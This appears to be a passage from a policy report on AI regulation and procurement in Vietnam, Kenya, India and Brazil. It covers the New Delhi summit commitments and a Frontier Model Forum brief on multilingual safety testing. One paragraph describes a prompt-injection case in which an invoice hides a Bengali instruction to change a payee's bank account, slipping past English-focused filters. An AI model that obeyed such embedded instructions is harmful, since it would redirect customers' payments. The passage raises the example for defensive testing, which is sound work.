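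Vietnam's high-risk list shows a possible weakness of sector rules. Its two banking entries cover high-value transactions that an AI system carries out without human control, and credit decisions made without independent approval by a credit officer. The Hanoi lender could therefore leave the high-risk category by having an officer approve each loan. An officer who had to approve 200 loans in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, and would probably accept almost everything the assistant recommended. A regulator could check for this by comparing how often officers overrule the system with how often its advice turns out to be wrong.

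Rules for medical products usually put the main duties on the company that markets a product for a medical purpose. OpenAI doesn't offer its models for diagnosis or treatment, so a start-up that sold a diagnostic tool based on one would probably be the responsible manufacturer. The start-up could test the tool and submit the results, but OpenAI might later change a filter or retire the model. Approval would offer better protection if the start-up had to repeat a short test regularly and report any model change to the regulator.

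A government can also set conditions when it buys. It doesn't need authority over foreign companies to do this, because a vendor that dislikes the conditions can choose not to bid. Like other joint buyers, a health ministry buying for a thousand clinics could demand safety results for each language and notice of changes. It could also demand permission for a university to publish its own test results.

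So far, purchasing rules seem to focus on helping AI companies find customers. Vietnam's law calls for AI products and services to get priority in public tenders, and Digital Policy Alert records that purchasing provisions in the decree took effect in May. A separate article of the law, which is more useful for safety, requires agencies that run high-risk systems to prepare an impact assessment and publish it, except for any secrets and personal data.

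There is little evidence that public buyers reward careful testing. The teams that Eticas assessed gained no advantage in tenders, and even the US government's special terms with vendors mostly concern legal matters. A ministry that wants safety results would have to ask for them explicitly.

### The New Delhi commitments

Government AI summits have moved from safety towards adoption. Nidhi Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces the change from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which focused on existential risks, to the February 2026 New Delhi summit, which focused on development and the spread of AI.

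On February 19, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two pledges from companies. The companies promised to produce evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They also promised to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations, tests of how well AI works in different languages and local settings.

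TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the pact's participants, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. It names no Chinese developer, although many African firms build on Chinese open-weight models. The pact's commitments are voluntary, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The separate declaration that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed at the summit is also voluntary, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes it as non-binding.

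The most detailed follow-up so far seems to be the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual tests for severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which cites the commitments. The Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that nobody knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters around them, or both, so it recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. This would also help API customers, because their protections differ from those of app users.

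For severe risks, the brief recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Testers would first check what a person can learn from a web search in the same language. If dangerous details are easy to find in Russian but not in Somali, the same answer from the model could help a Somali speaker more than a Russian speaker.

The brief also warns about hidden instructions in languages that a developer's filters handle poorly. For example, a bank's assistant might read an invoice that contains an instruction in Bengali to change the payee's account number. A filter that mainly detects English attacks could miss it. The bank could include such an invoice in its own tests without waiting for the vendor.

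A translated test can give unreliable results if the model's training data contained the English original, because the model may do unusually well on the translation too, and the developer may not notice why. The brief recommends new tests by native speakers, and cites a challenge in Singapore where more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

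These recommendations are useful, but they have no deadline and include no results for the members' models. In September, Anthropic still gave only one combined rate for Fable 5.1's general safety test, which the brief doesn't cover, and a deployer in Kenya had no more information about Kiswahili than before the summit.

### Adoption, domestic models or binding duties

People who put adoption first worry that rules will keep useful products from those who need them. The Kenyan committee objected on these grounds, and Ngugi considers the objection well founded because most local AI firms are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that a speaker at the New Delhi summit, offering American help, argued that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable". This advice isn't disinterested, because American vendors would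 benefit from that policy.

The best evidence for adopting AI faster comes from Penda's clinics in Kenya, where clinicians made fewer errors with the AI tool. A rule that delayed such a tool by two years could harm patients. But Penda also coached its staff and investigated incidents, which a sensible rule would require anyway.

Supporters of domestic models want protection against foreign suppliers that may withdraw a model or neglect a language. The June suspension is their strongest example. Vietnam's law promises state investment in models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages, and vouchers to help small firms pay for computing. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems can also get legal protection during supervised tests. Important applications in essential sectors will have to run on national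 infrastructure, which could push them from foreign APIs to local or downloaded models.

A national AI programme can still need a lot of foreign technology. India has agreed to host an 8-exaflop supercomputer under its own data rules, but the money comes from the United Arab Emirates and the chips are American. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries and recommends managed interdependence instead. Joshi cites a finding that Nvidia supplied graphics processors for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects a US think tank tracked worldwide.

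A domestic developer is easier to oversee because a regulator can visit its office and inspect its records. This advantage shrinks if the developer starts from a foreign open-weight model, as the maker of Uganda's Sunflower did with Qwen, because the developer may not know what the original training data contained. Local models also need the same safety tests as imported ones. Some of the local models that Choi and colleagues tested looked safe mainly because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent.

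Rules for domestic developers can increase imports of AI models. Brazil's bill would make companies pay for copyrighted works they use to train commercial models. The Rio Times reports industry warnings that this would push training abroad, while artists and cultural organisations answer that companies would otherwise profit from their work without paying. If the industry is right, Brazil's stricter rules could leave it with less control over the models its firms use.

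The main argument for binding duties on vendors and importers is that vendors have not done enough voluntarily. Their standard contracts include no commitments on safety in a customer's language, and the large US developers rarely publish safety results for each language. European disclosure rules probably don't help a firm that serves only Kenyans. Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* reports that some analysts thought Kenya's bill did too little about liability, data sovereignty and local relevance, so a weaker law would not satisfy all of the bill's opponents.

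A duty also needs somebody to enforce it. Most employers covered by New York City's audit rule for hiring tools had published no audit, even though the city had jurisdiction over them. A small country would have a better chance of enforcing a short list of duties for vendors that sell to banks, hospitals and public agencies. Those vendors would have to state which languages they have tested, give the results, and tell customers about safety problems. The buyer would remain responsible for testing its own product. Kenya's health ministry could start by asking for Kiswahili test results in its next tender, without waiting for the Senate to act.
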